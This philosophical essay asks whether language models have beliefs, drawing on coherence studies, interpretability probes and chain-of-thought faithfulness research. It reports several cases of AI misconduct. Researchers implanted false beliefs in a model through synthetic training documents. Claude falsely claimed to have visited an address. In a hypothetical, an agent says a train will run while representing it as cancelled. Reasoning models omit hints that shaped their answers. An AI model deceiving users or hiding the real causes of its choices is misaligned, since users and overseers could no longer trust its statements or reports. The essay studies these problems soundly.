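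Even if a language model's outputs were meaningless, the model might still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud by their sounds. We can ask whether the sentences mean anything when she says them, but nobody would doubt that she has beliefs. Similarly, someone could deny that the travel agent has the intentions needed for literal meaning and still think it intends to book a seat.

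### Belief, quasi-belief and F-belief

Another objection to interpretationism is that it implies that too many things have minds. If beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour, a chess program seems to have them. Lederman and Mahowald are not troubled by this, since many philosophers who aren't interpretationists also think that spiders and fish have beliefs.

Shevlin tries to distinguish language models from chess programs. A chess program's "beliefs" are only about the game, while a language model has belief-like states about almost anything people write about, and it can combine them to reach new conclusions. He also suggests that states can be more or less like typical beliefs in several respects, such as how they respond to evidence and how widely a system uses them in reasoning. Human beliefs vary in these respects too. People with Capgras delusion think an impostor has replaced a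 close relative, but they often don't ask where the real relative has gone. Shevlin's proposal handles such cases well, but it means the question "Does the model believe this?" may have no simple answer.

In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers introduced terminology that avoids the dispute about what belief is. A system has a *quasi-belief* that the train is cancelled if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Quasi-desires are defined in the same way. An interpretationist will say that quasi-beliefs are beliefs, while a representationalist will say that some of them may not be.

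The prefix "quasi-" makes a version of the first premise true by definition, so only the claim about behaviour needs evidence. People who disagree about the nature of belief can agree that the travel agent quasi-believes that the 18:10 is cancelled, and use this to predict what it will do. Block's lookup machine also has quasi-beliefs, which is not a problem.

With the prefix "quasi-", however, we can no longer draw the conclusions that made the original question interesting. An agent that quasi-believes the 18:10 is cancelled and says it will run has not necessarily lied, and if it fails to get what it quasi-desires, nothing bad has necessarily happened to it. The prefix also doesn't solve the puzzle about new names. The standard theory requires an intention to introduce a name, and someone who attributes only quasi-intentions to GPT-4 would have to argue that these are enough.

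Grzankowski and colleagues introduce a bolder term, *F-belief*, named after Fodor. An F-belief is an inner state that represents something and has the causal role that everyday psychology gives to belief. They consider the objection that redefining "belief" makes it trivial to say that a model has beliefs, and reply that F-beliefs are a real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. Unlike a quasi-belief, an F-belief requires something particular inside the system. Block's machine would have no F-beliefs if, as seems likely, its stored conversations don't play the right causal role.

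### A narrower aim

In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks whether models converse for reasons, as people do. He prefers this to asking whether they understand, because understanding is hard to measure. For example, he can partly understand a sentence about elm, ash and beech trees without being able to tell the trees apart. People ask questions because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. A model may only be trying to make a suitable next move in a conversation, as a chess program tries to make a good move.

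An interpretationist can accept this reading, because it still attributes an aim to the model. But the beliefs that go with this aim would be about which replies are suitable rather than about trains. The two readings give the same predictions as long as the suitable reply is also the true and helpful one. They differ if the user has seen the 18:10 on an old timetable and writes, "The 18:10's fine, isn't it?" An agent that only wants to say something she will welcome has a reason to agree, while one that wants to get her to Leeds has a reason to correct her.

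The narrower reading fits a chatbot better than an agent that checks the timetable unprompted and changes a booking before it says anything. A defender of this reading could count these actions as suitable moves too. But if any sensible action counts, attributing the aim of making suitable moves explains no more than attributing to the apple a desire to reach the ground.

### What each position says of the travel agent

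Suppose the travel agent puts together two itineraries and labels them "Heron" and "Wren". The user chooses Heron, and the agent books the 19:05 and the connecting bus. Nobody had called this itinerary "Heron" before, since it didn't exist a minute earlier.

| Position | Does the agent believe that the 18:10 is cancelled? | Does "Heron" refer to the itinerary? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald apply it | Yes, if this explains its behaviour well | Yes, if the agent intended it to |
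| Bibliotechnism | No | Only if the reference comes from people |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Perhaps, depending on how stable its behaviour is | They set this question aside |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Their argument about meaning doesn't settle this | No |
| Chalmers | It quasi-believes it | Only if a quasi-intention is enough |
| The narrower reading | It believes that saying so would be suitable | Only if making a suitable move can include naming something |

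"Heron" is a better test of bibliotechnism than "Marion Starlight", because the agent does more with the name than write about it. A reader has to connect the frog's croak with rain, since nothing else the frog does depends on what "rain" means in English. But the agent's bookings depend on which itinerary it has labelled "Heron". If it had given that label to the other itinerary, the same reply from the user would have led it to book different seats. A bibliotechnist can still say that the name gets its meaning from the user, who reads it and chooses it. But the user can't have decided which itinerary it stood for, because the agent had already assigned the name when it sent her the list.

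## Which system is interpreted, and how coherent it is

While the travel agent uses "Heron" for the user's itinerary, the same network may be running thousands of other conversations, where "Heron" may mean a different journey or a bird. That isn't a contradiction, because nobody expects the name to carry over between chats. But suppose the network tells one user that the 18:10 is cancelled and tells another, who has pasted in that morning's timetable, that it will run. If both statements come from one believer, it contradicts itself, but if each conversation has its own believer, the two disagree and each may be consistent.

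An interpreter has to decide which statements and actions are a system's own before she can judge how coherent it is. But she also has to consider coherence when making that decision, because for an interpretationist a believer is something whose behaviour makes sense as a whole.

### Four candidates

A user might mean at least four things by "the travel agent".

| Candidate | What it consists of | What has to fit together |
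|---|---|---|
| The trained network | A set of weights | Its outputs in every conversation |
| One conversation | The network's replies within one growing text | The replies in that text |
| The persona | A character that training or a prompt establishes | Whatever the network writes in that character |
| The agent with memory and tools | The network, its instructions, its stored records and the software it can operate | What it says and does for as long as the records last |

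A candidate system that covers more outputs has more opportunities to contradict itself. But coherence alone is not a good reason to choose the smallest candidate, because an interpreter could make anyone coherent by dividing their outputs finely enough. For example, she could interpret a man who tells his boss that he loves his job and tells his wife that he hates it as two sincere people. Nobody accepts this, because a single set of beliefs and desires, including a desire to keep the job, predicts both remarks better. A good division should improve our predictions, and we should be able to draw it without first looking for the contradictions it removes. Dividing outputs by conversation meets the second condition, since anyone can see where a conversation starts and stops.

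Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to an abstract model or the hardware that runs it. The hardware is a poor candidate because several machines may produce the replies in one conversation, and one machine may serve many users. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which is a single cart to the customer even though machines around the world maintain it. "Virtual" here doesn't mean fictional, because the travel agent responds to what its user says, while a fictional character like Frodo can't respond to a reader.

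Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this covers the mechanics of conversations but leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. But an interpreter who only wants to attribute beliefs needs to know which outputs to interpret together, and the mechanics help with that.

A chatbot that forgets every conversation fits Chalmers's account well. The travel agent fits it less well, because it can look up what it told the user last week. If the user opens two chats at once, and both can read and add to the same records, it is unclear whether she is dealing with one agent or two. This is like a firm in which two clerks share a file. We might say that the firm believes what is in the file, while each clerk also believes some things he hasn't written down yet.

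### Role play and the player

In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his co-authors recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. Users could then say what the character believes and wants without attributing beliefs or desires to the network. Shanahan adds that the network may play a distribution of characters at once instead of one fixed character.

In a game of twenty questions, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and puts yes-or-no questions to it. When she gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If she regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who had an object in mind would name the same one both times. On Shanahan's account, the text so far was compatible with many characters, each thinking of a different object, and generating the last reply selected one of them. So a chatbot may lack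 a belief that it seems to express, even when its answers are perfectly consistent. A system can avoid this by writing the object into hidden notes before the first question, provided the notes stay available.

A persona can also be coherent when the agent behind it isn't. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. These remarks fit together if they come from a human shopkeeper, but the system had no way to deliver goods in a blazer. Interpreting the shopkeeper would help someone predict the system's next message, but a customer waiting for her order should interpret the agent and its tools.

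Shevlin objects that role play presupposes a player. When an improvising actor's character sounds angry, it is because the actor intends to portray anger. If the network has no beliefs or intentions, something else must explain why treating its character as a believer works so well. Shevlin considers a comparison with the Surrealists' game of "exquisite corpse", in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result often makes sense although no one planned it. He thinks this comparison suits networks that have only learned to continue text, since they drift between voices and goals. It is less convincing for later assistants, which keep a stable character while they search the web, take in new information and deal with other agents.

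Shanahan and his co-authors acknowledge the difficulty. This difficulty shows that "role play" can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the player's beliefs resemble the character's. An actor playing a lost tourist usually knows the way home. If a network is a player in this sense, it should sometimes retain information that its character lacks.

### Facts from prompts and facts from training

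In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, believe 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022, and some were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. In one method, they asserted the claim in a carefully written prompt. In another, they trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A third method, editing the weights directly, worked poorly.

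Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model used each claim in inference and action. A model that believes bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F should use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven, and take it into account when it estimates what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. Both prompted and trained models passed most of these tests, though less reliably for the absurd claims.

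The methods gave different results when the experimenters challenged the model. They either told it that it had just been trained on something false and should say what it actually believed, or had a second model argue against it for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the trained model usually kept it and argued back, except on some of the absurd claims. Extra time to reason made little difference to a second trained model, Qwen3-32B.

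The experiment shows that some characters are easier to dislodge than others. It gives weaker support to the natural view that the network is like an actor, with beliefs of its own apart from those of its characters. On that view, the prompt changed only what the character in that conversation believed, while training changed what the network believed, and the prompted model dropped its part when told to say what it actually believed. But that instruction was another prompt, and it may only have called up a different character, such as the usual helpful assistant.

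### Preferences across conversations

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether networks have consistent preferences across conversations. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They put each pair in both orders and sampled several answers. They then looked for a set of values that would predict the choices, on the assumption that the value of an outcome varies randomly around an average:

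P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that value, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x's average is 1 higher than the other outcome's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

One norm they tested was transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers x to y and y to z not prefer z to x. A chooser who tossed a coin for every pair would violate it in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models violated it in less than 1% of triples. The larger models also came closer to satisfying the norm of expected utility, which requires valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results.

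Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest. This is some evidence that the rankings guide other answers, but the test compares only verbal answers, so it doesn't show whether the rankings also guide actions.

The method is lenient in that it would count a model that always chose the first option as indifferent between the outcomes. Such a model would pick each outcome half the time once the experimenters had swapped the order, even though its answers to the same question in the two orders would conflict.

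Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested a different norm, stability when a question's form changes but its meaning doesn't. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions about values, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. On a 0-to-1 scale, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between human respondents from different countries. The shifts were large, but the comparison doesn't show that people are steadier, because it doesn't measure how far the same people would shift. The wording and layout of surveys affect human answers too.

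Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries and allowed it to answer "no preference", it gave that answer every time. When they removed that option, it favoured some countries over others.

These results are compatible if GPT-4o was indifferent and had a habit of breaking ties in favour of certain countries. A mere tie-breaker shouldn't outweigh nine extra lives, but the figure of ten depends on how Mazeika and colleagues calculated it. They fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the value that the model placed on N lives from each country. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is

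N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

If b₂ − b₁ is 0.23, the exchange rate is about 1.3 when a is 1 and about 10 when a is 0.1. A model that barely responded to the numbers could therefore seem to value some people ten times as much as others because of a slight preference between countries. Khan and colleagues didn't recalculate the exchange rates, so this explanation is possible but not established.

### Probabilities in one conversation and in many

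Tests of more recent models concern belief more directly. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how likely a share price was to rise or fall by various amounts the next day. The norm was that a model's probabilities should fit together, so that nobody could guarantee a profit by betting against them. Each model answered 14 related questions about each of 100 cases, with every question in a separate session.

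In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for a small change in either direction. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by how far one would have to move the probabilities to make the whole set consistent, counting only the largest move. On average this was about 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and about 20 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since someone who is certain that every share will rise by 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

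Irrelevant remarks such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, by a factor of about ten in the worst cases. If the battery remark pulls the probabilities of both a rise and a fall towards 70%, they add up to more than 100%. Chance variation explains little of the model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were the same in all five repetitions.

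When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. For this test, the conversation was a more coherent subject than the network. The persona doesn't explain the difference, since the instructions always described the model as a probabilistic forecaster. But a model that sees all the questions together can adjust its answers to make them consistent, so their consistency doesn't show that it had settled degrees of belief beforehand.

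Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test how models change their probabilities in response to evidence. The norm is Bayes' rule. Suppose the travel agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the 18:10 being cancelled and then receives a warning of disruption, which the operator sends before 90% of cancellations but also before 10% of trains that run. The new probability should be

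(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered directly. Models that reasoned first did much better and could stay consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even on problems with no exact formula. In these tests, the system that follows Bayes' rule is the network together with its written reasoning and tools. People also need paper or a calculator for such problems, and we don't attribute their beliefs to the calculator.

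Neither study compares the models with people on the same questions. Most of the students who answered Tversky and Kahneman's question about Linda made a worse mistake than a discrepancy of three percentage points, but the question was designed to mislead them.

### How much incoherence an interpretation can absorb

Lederman and Mahowald's standard for a good explanation suggests that an attribution stops being useful when someone who knows only the question's wording can predict the answer as well as someone who also knows the belief or preference. GPT-4o's ranking of countries comes close to failing this test, because whether the model expressed any preference depended on the options it was given. Its preference for a pet parrot over some disaster would probably pass, since few changes of wording would reverse it.

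Even when incoherence doesn't prevent an interpreter from attributing beliefs to a system, it limits how precise those attributions can be. An interpreter could reasonably say that GPT-OSS-120B thinks a rise is 40% likely, and that a separate conversation might give a slightly different figure. If a model's probabilities are typically 20 percentage points away from the nearest consistent set, the difference between 40% and 60% may mean nothing. The interpreter could still say that the model thinks some events are very likely and others very unlikely.

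Graded belief can mean two things. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.5 has a complete attitude of uncertainty. A person can also partly believe something, so that the belief guides some of her conclusions and actions but not others. The second sense fits some of the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model. After training on documents about the inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Calling this 50% confidence would be wrong, since the model didn't hedge in either task.

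The belief is better described as limited to some tasks. People have beliefs like this too. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalls that he once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs were inconsistent together, and he used different ones on different occasions. An interpreter would have predicted his movements well by treating the beliefs separately, but not by concluding that he had no beliefs about the street.

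Once Lewis noticed the conflict, he gave up the first two beliefs and concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast-southwest. This suggests a test for whether to divide a system's beliefs by task. If the parts belong to one believer, it should make some effort to reconcile them when they are brought together in one conversation. The travel agent that tells one user the 18:10 is cancelled and another that it will run should check the timetable when someone shows it both messages. If it instead agrees with whichever message came last, the interpreter has good grounds for attributing beliefs to the agent only within each conversation, or for doubting that the agent has any beliefs on this subject.

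A partly coherent system may therefore have better beliefs about some subjects than others, and none about some. The travel agent might have precise beliefs about tonight's trains, vague ones about tomorrow's weather and none about the value of lives in different countries. Davidson's claim that beliefs come in large, connected sets limits this variation, since a belief about a cancelled train requires many others about trains, but it doesn't require equally good beliefs about everything.

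### Coherence learned from human text

A sceptic may object that models only imitate the coherence of the people who wrote their training text. Those people mostly had consistent beliefs and preferences, so a network that reproduces their sentences will reproduce some of that consistency. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of larger models were more alike, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

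Language models also show some human inconsistencies. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between $1,000 immediately and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of up to five years. Its choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, as people's tend to, rather than an exponential one. Hyperbolic discounting, unlike exponential discounting, can make preferences reverse as time passes. For example, someone may prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, but choose the $1,000 when the twelve months are up.

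An interpretationist can accept all this and reply that a pattern's origin doesn't matter as long as the pattern extends to new cases. Children also learn from adults which claims conflict and which follow, and we don't say their consistency belongs to their parents. Filbry and colleagues used fictional proteins in some of their tests, with invented names and randomly chosen probabilities, so no human text could contain the answers. A model that gets these right must at least have learned a method.

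The reply suits Dennett better than Davidson, because Davidson's view of Swampman makes what a speaker means depend on the speaker's history. It also won't persuade a representationalist, who wants to know what produces the coherence inside the network. But imitation should interest even an interpretationist. A network that has learned to continue the text of many different people has had to learn how each of them stays consistent, and has had much less need to make them agree with each other. If that is how models acquire their coherence, we should expect more of it within a conversation than between conversations, unless later training or a shared memory also encourages consistency between conversations.

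## What evidence from inside a model adds

A representationalist who suspects that a model's coherence comes from imitation can look inside the network for its source. Engineers can read every number the network computes, change any of them, and rerun the same prompt from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. Representationalists hope to use this access to find an inner state that functions as a belief. If they succeed, they will be able to identify the travel agent's belief that the 18:10 is cancelled as a specific pattern of activity in the network.

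Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this is also the practical way to study language models. Offering a model bets reveals little, since it can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They therefore propose looking inside the network for something that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the network uses to generate text. They also thought that models had too little behaviour to interpret, because models could only produce text and did no long-term planning. That is less true of an agent that books trains, but its inner states can be examined too.

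### How a probe works, and what intervention adds

When a network processes a sentence, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. To train a probe, researchers record one such list for each of many sentences they have labelled true or false, and then fit a formula that recovers the labels from the numbers alone. A simple version is

P(true) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the recorded list, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · a multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum of w · a and b into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the probe classifies a sentence as true if the activity it produces lies far enough along that direction. Researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

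If the probe does well, the activity carries information about truth, but the network may not use that information. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without a description of the board or the rules. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The activity might have recorded only the moves, and the probes might have learned to compute the board from them, so the researchers altered the activity to represent a different board. The network's next moves changed to suit that board, so it was using the information the probes had found. Later studies suggest that the network represents the board in a less unified way than this result implies, by combining many local rules of thumb, some of which conflict.

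Intervention can also help explain mistakes. Millière and Buckner give the example of a network that writes a plural verb after a singular subject, as in "The key to the cabinets are". If a probe of the network's internal activity classifies the subject as plural, and changing that activity to singular makes the network write "is", we have some evidence that an inner state misrepresented the subject. But they add that probes and interventions can't by themselves show that the state was wrong. For that, we need a theory of what the state is supposed to track, such as Millikan's, which appeals to the history that selected it.

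### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein think an inner state is more like a belief the better it meets four standards:

- *Accuracy*: the state should mostly track the truth on questions the model can be expected to answer. Otherwise it couldn't help to explain the model's success.
- *Coherence*: if the state marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and the negation of either as false. It should cover sentences joined by "and" or "or" as well.
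- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state should work for trains, cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the network should rely on the state when it produces its output. If researchers shift the state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model might advise someone to take a newspaper out in the rain.

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, so a probe may detect something else those facts share, such as being easy to verify online, instead of truth. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers, since the number of stars in the Milky Way, for example, must be either even or odd. But what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth, so this test may not distinguish the two.

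These standards are themselves norms. Accuracy and coherence closely match the two parts of Davidson's principle of charity, a connection Herrmann and Levinstein draw themselves. The interpreter on the platform assumed that the porter was mostly right and didn't contradict himself, and researchers now assume the same about a pattern of activity when they decide whether to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that states be reasonable given the model's evidence, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity, but they required truth instead because it is easier to test and better explains success.

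So representationalists still need standards of reasoning when they look inside a model. They can reply that the standards only help detect beliefs, as a thermometer helps detect a fever, and that a state could be a belief without meeting them. This reply works well for uniformity, which Herrmann and Levinstein call a pragmatic requirement. They say a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, although researchers might have no systematic way to read them. The reply works less well for coherence, because if a model's state marked "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false, it would be hard to say what belief the researchers had failed to detect.

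### The search for a direction of truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that in large enough models, true and false statements separate along a line, and that shifting a model's internal activity along this line can make it treat a true statement as false. But the line seemed to run in different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities.

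Lennart Bürger and colleagues concluded that there are two directions. One tracks truth whatever the form of the sentence, and the other reverses when the sentence is negated. Made-up numbers show how this could account for the failure of the early probes:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
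| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements could separate them perfectly using the sum, but it would then do no better than chance on the last two.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, count a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues among the evidence that researchers can overcome many of these problems, but they still see no consensus on whether language models have beliefs. They also find it odd to call something a belief if the network has a direction for truth but rarely uses it.

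Newer methods let researchers study a model without deciding in advance what to look for. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work from 2025 that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku turned a prompt into an answer. Before writing a line of verse, the model activated features for words that could rhyme at the end of the line. In 2026 another group trained language models to take a network's activity as input and answer questions about it in plain English. This is convenient, but the answers also come from a language model, so someone has to check them.

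The work on rhyme bears on intention as well as belief. Friedman and Duede discuss Williams's view that such states have some features of intentions but lack the usual kind of commitment. For example, when a model had apparently settled on ending a line with "hat", the alternative "cat" still affected what it wrote. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and choose a plan A that leaves it open. A travel agent that books a flexible ticket for the 19:05, in case the operator reinstates the 18:10, can still intend to send the user on the 19:05.

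### Reading whole attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers points out that it isn't enough to find concepts in a network. The concepts of the 18:10 and of cancellation might be active whether the agent believed that the train was cancelled, believed that it wasn't, or wanted it to be. He calls the search for complete attitudes *propositional interpretability*. Its long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For the travel agent, part of the log might look like this:

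- Goal: the user reaches Leeds in time for dinner.
- Judgement (credence 0.97): the 18:10 is cancelled.
- Goal: book the 19:05.

Davidson's interpreter would have to work out what a person believes and wants from behaviour, and Lewis's from all the physical facts. Lewis didn't think anyone could carry out his version, because nobody knows enough about another person's brain. Chalmers thinks it is now practical for artificial systems, since researchers can start from a network's structure, weights, activity and history.

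Researchers may also need facts about a system's surroundings. Two files with identical weights would give the same reading on every probe, even if only one of them came from dealing with trains. Davidson's view implies that only that file could mean trains. Chalmers suggests that for many purposes researchers could ignore this difference and describe only the content that depends on a system's inner states.

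Current methods can't produce such a log. One uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity using a few units from a very large set. When Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest version had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. That is good evidence that the model has the concept, but thinking of a bridge isn't the same as believing something about it. Another team worked out how a network binds concepts together and could read whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only in a small artificial world. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals, because researchers have no independent record of a system's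 goals to use in labeling examples.

### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede argue that even a state that meets the four standards might not be a belief. It might be what Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. Suppose a human travel agent thinks the 19:05 train will probably be on time. She may still plan as if it will be ten minutes late when a missed connection would leave her customer stranded overnight, but she won't bother when buses leave every five minutes. Her belief is the same in both cases, but what she accepts depends on what is at stake.

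Acceptances can guide action, occur in many domains and be fairly coherent, so many inner states could pass as either beliefs or acceptances. A probe trained on labelled sentences in a single setting would not distinguish the two. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They conclude that researchers must observe behaviour in varied settings, changing the evidence and the stakes to see which the state responds to. They suggest varying a model's training and instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it retains.

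This is a good objection to the way researchers have mostly used probes, but it shows that they need varied settings, not quite that they need behaviour. Researchers could read the travel agent's inner state while changing the cost of a missed connection. If its estimate of the delay stayed the same and only its plan changed, they would have inner evidence of a belief that differed from what the agent accepted. They would still need behaviour to check that they were reading the right state, since how a state is used depends on what the network goes on to do. A single setting can mislead, as with the model that used an implanted law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text.

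### When behaviour and inner states disagree

Suppose researchers test whether the travel agent's behaviour fits the belief that the 18:10 is cancelled, and also look for an inner state with that content. The two tests have four possible combinations of results.

| Behaviour | Inner state | Representationalists | Davidson and Dennett | Sellars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits | Found | Belief | Belief, though Davidson also requires a history | A thought, if the state has the right role |
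| Fits | Not found | No belief, unless the search missed it | Belief, with the same proviso | No thought, unless the search missed it |
| Doesn't fit | Found | Belief, if the state is still used | No belief, unless a wider pattern makes sense of the behaviour | A thought, if the state has the right role |
| Doesn't fit | Not found | No belief | No belief | No thought |

Brandom isn't in the table because his answer would be the same in every row. On his view, if the agent is a speaker at all, it is committed to what it told the user. What researchers find inside it could affect how far she should trust its word, but wouldn't cancel the commitment.

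In the second row, Block's lookup machine is the extreme case. A more realistic case is a network that relies on many local rules, as Othello-GPT does on some accounts. Probes may then find no single state that means the 18:10 is cancelled, even though the agent does everything that someone with that belief would do. A representationalist could conclude that the agent has no such belief, or that the belief is spread over many states that together play its role. Sellars could say the same about a thought, because he leaves open what thoughts are made of. Dennett has less to explain, because he always treated what produces the pattern as a separate question.

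The third row includes lying. If the agent tells the user that the 18:10 will run but books her on the 19:05, and its inner state marks the 18:10 as cancelled, its behaviour as a whole makes sense assuming it believes the 18:10 is cancelled and has said otherwise. Interpretationists and representationalists can agree about this. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that reading a model's beliefs will help detect such deception.

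If the agent also books her on the 18:10, and removing the inner state doesn't change how the agent acts, the state fails the standard of use and neither side has reason to call it a belief. The two sides disagree when the state guides a few of the agent's actions but its behaviour as a whole makes better sense without the belief. Davidson would deny that the agent believed the train was cancelled, just as he did for the host who set off to meet the train despite the pattern in his brain. A representationalist could say that the agent had the belief and failed to act on it. More experiments could show exactly what the state affects, but not how much it must affect to count as a belief.

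### Stated reasons and actual causes

The user also wants to know whether the agent booked the 19:05 for the reason it gave. Researchers have tested this kind of explanation by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that favours one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably helped cause the switch, and researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

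Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models in this way. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

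Other measurements give higher rates. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained in reasoning. Young tested 12 openly available models with the six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues used, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 may differ because the studies used different hints or counted acknowledgements differently. In earlier work, Young classified the same answers with three methods and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

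The figures also depend on where researchers look. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of cases in the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% in their final answers. Someone who reads only the travel agent's message may therefore miss causes that its working notes mention. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks too, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. It might answer "yes" when asked whether the Leeds train is longer than the Hull train, and "yes" again when asked whether the Hull train is longer.

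Even if a model's explanation leaves out one cause, the reason it states may still have affected the answer. The hint may have led the model to write a one-sided argument, which then led it to the answer. To test this, researchers cut the written steps short or insert mistakes and see whether the answer changes. According to Young, one such study found that the effect varies a good deal between tasks. Millière and Buckner write that some models do even better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps, so the written steps may not help in the way they appear to.

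These results matter most on Davidson's account, in which a reason explains an action only if it helped cause it. An argument that had no effect on the answer doesn't explain it, even if the argument is sound and the model would defend it. One could test the travel agent's "because" by repeating the booking with the same prices but no cancellation notice. If the agent still chose the 19:05 when the 18:10 was running and would get her there in time, the cancellation probably didn't make the difference. If the agent switched to the 18:10, the cancellation was a cause, though Davidson would still ask whether it caused the choice in the right way.

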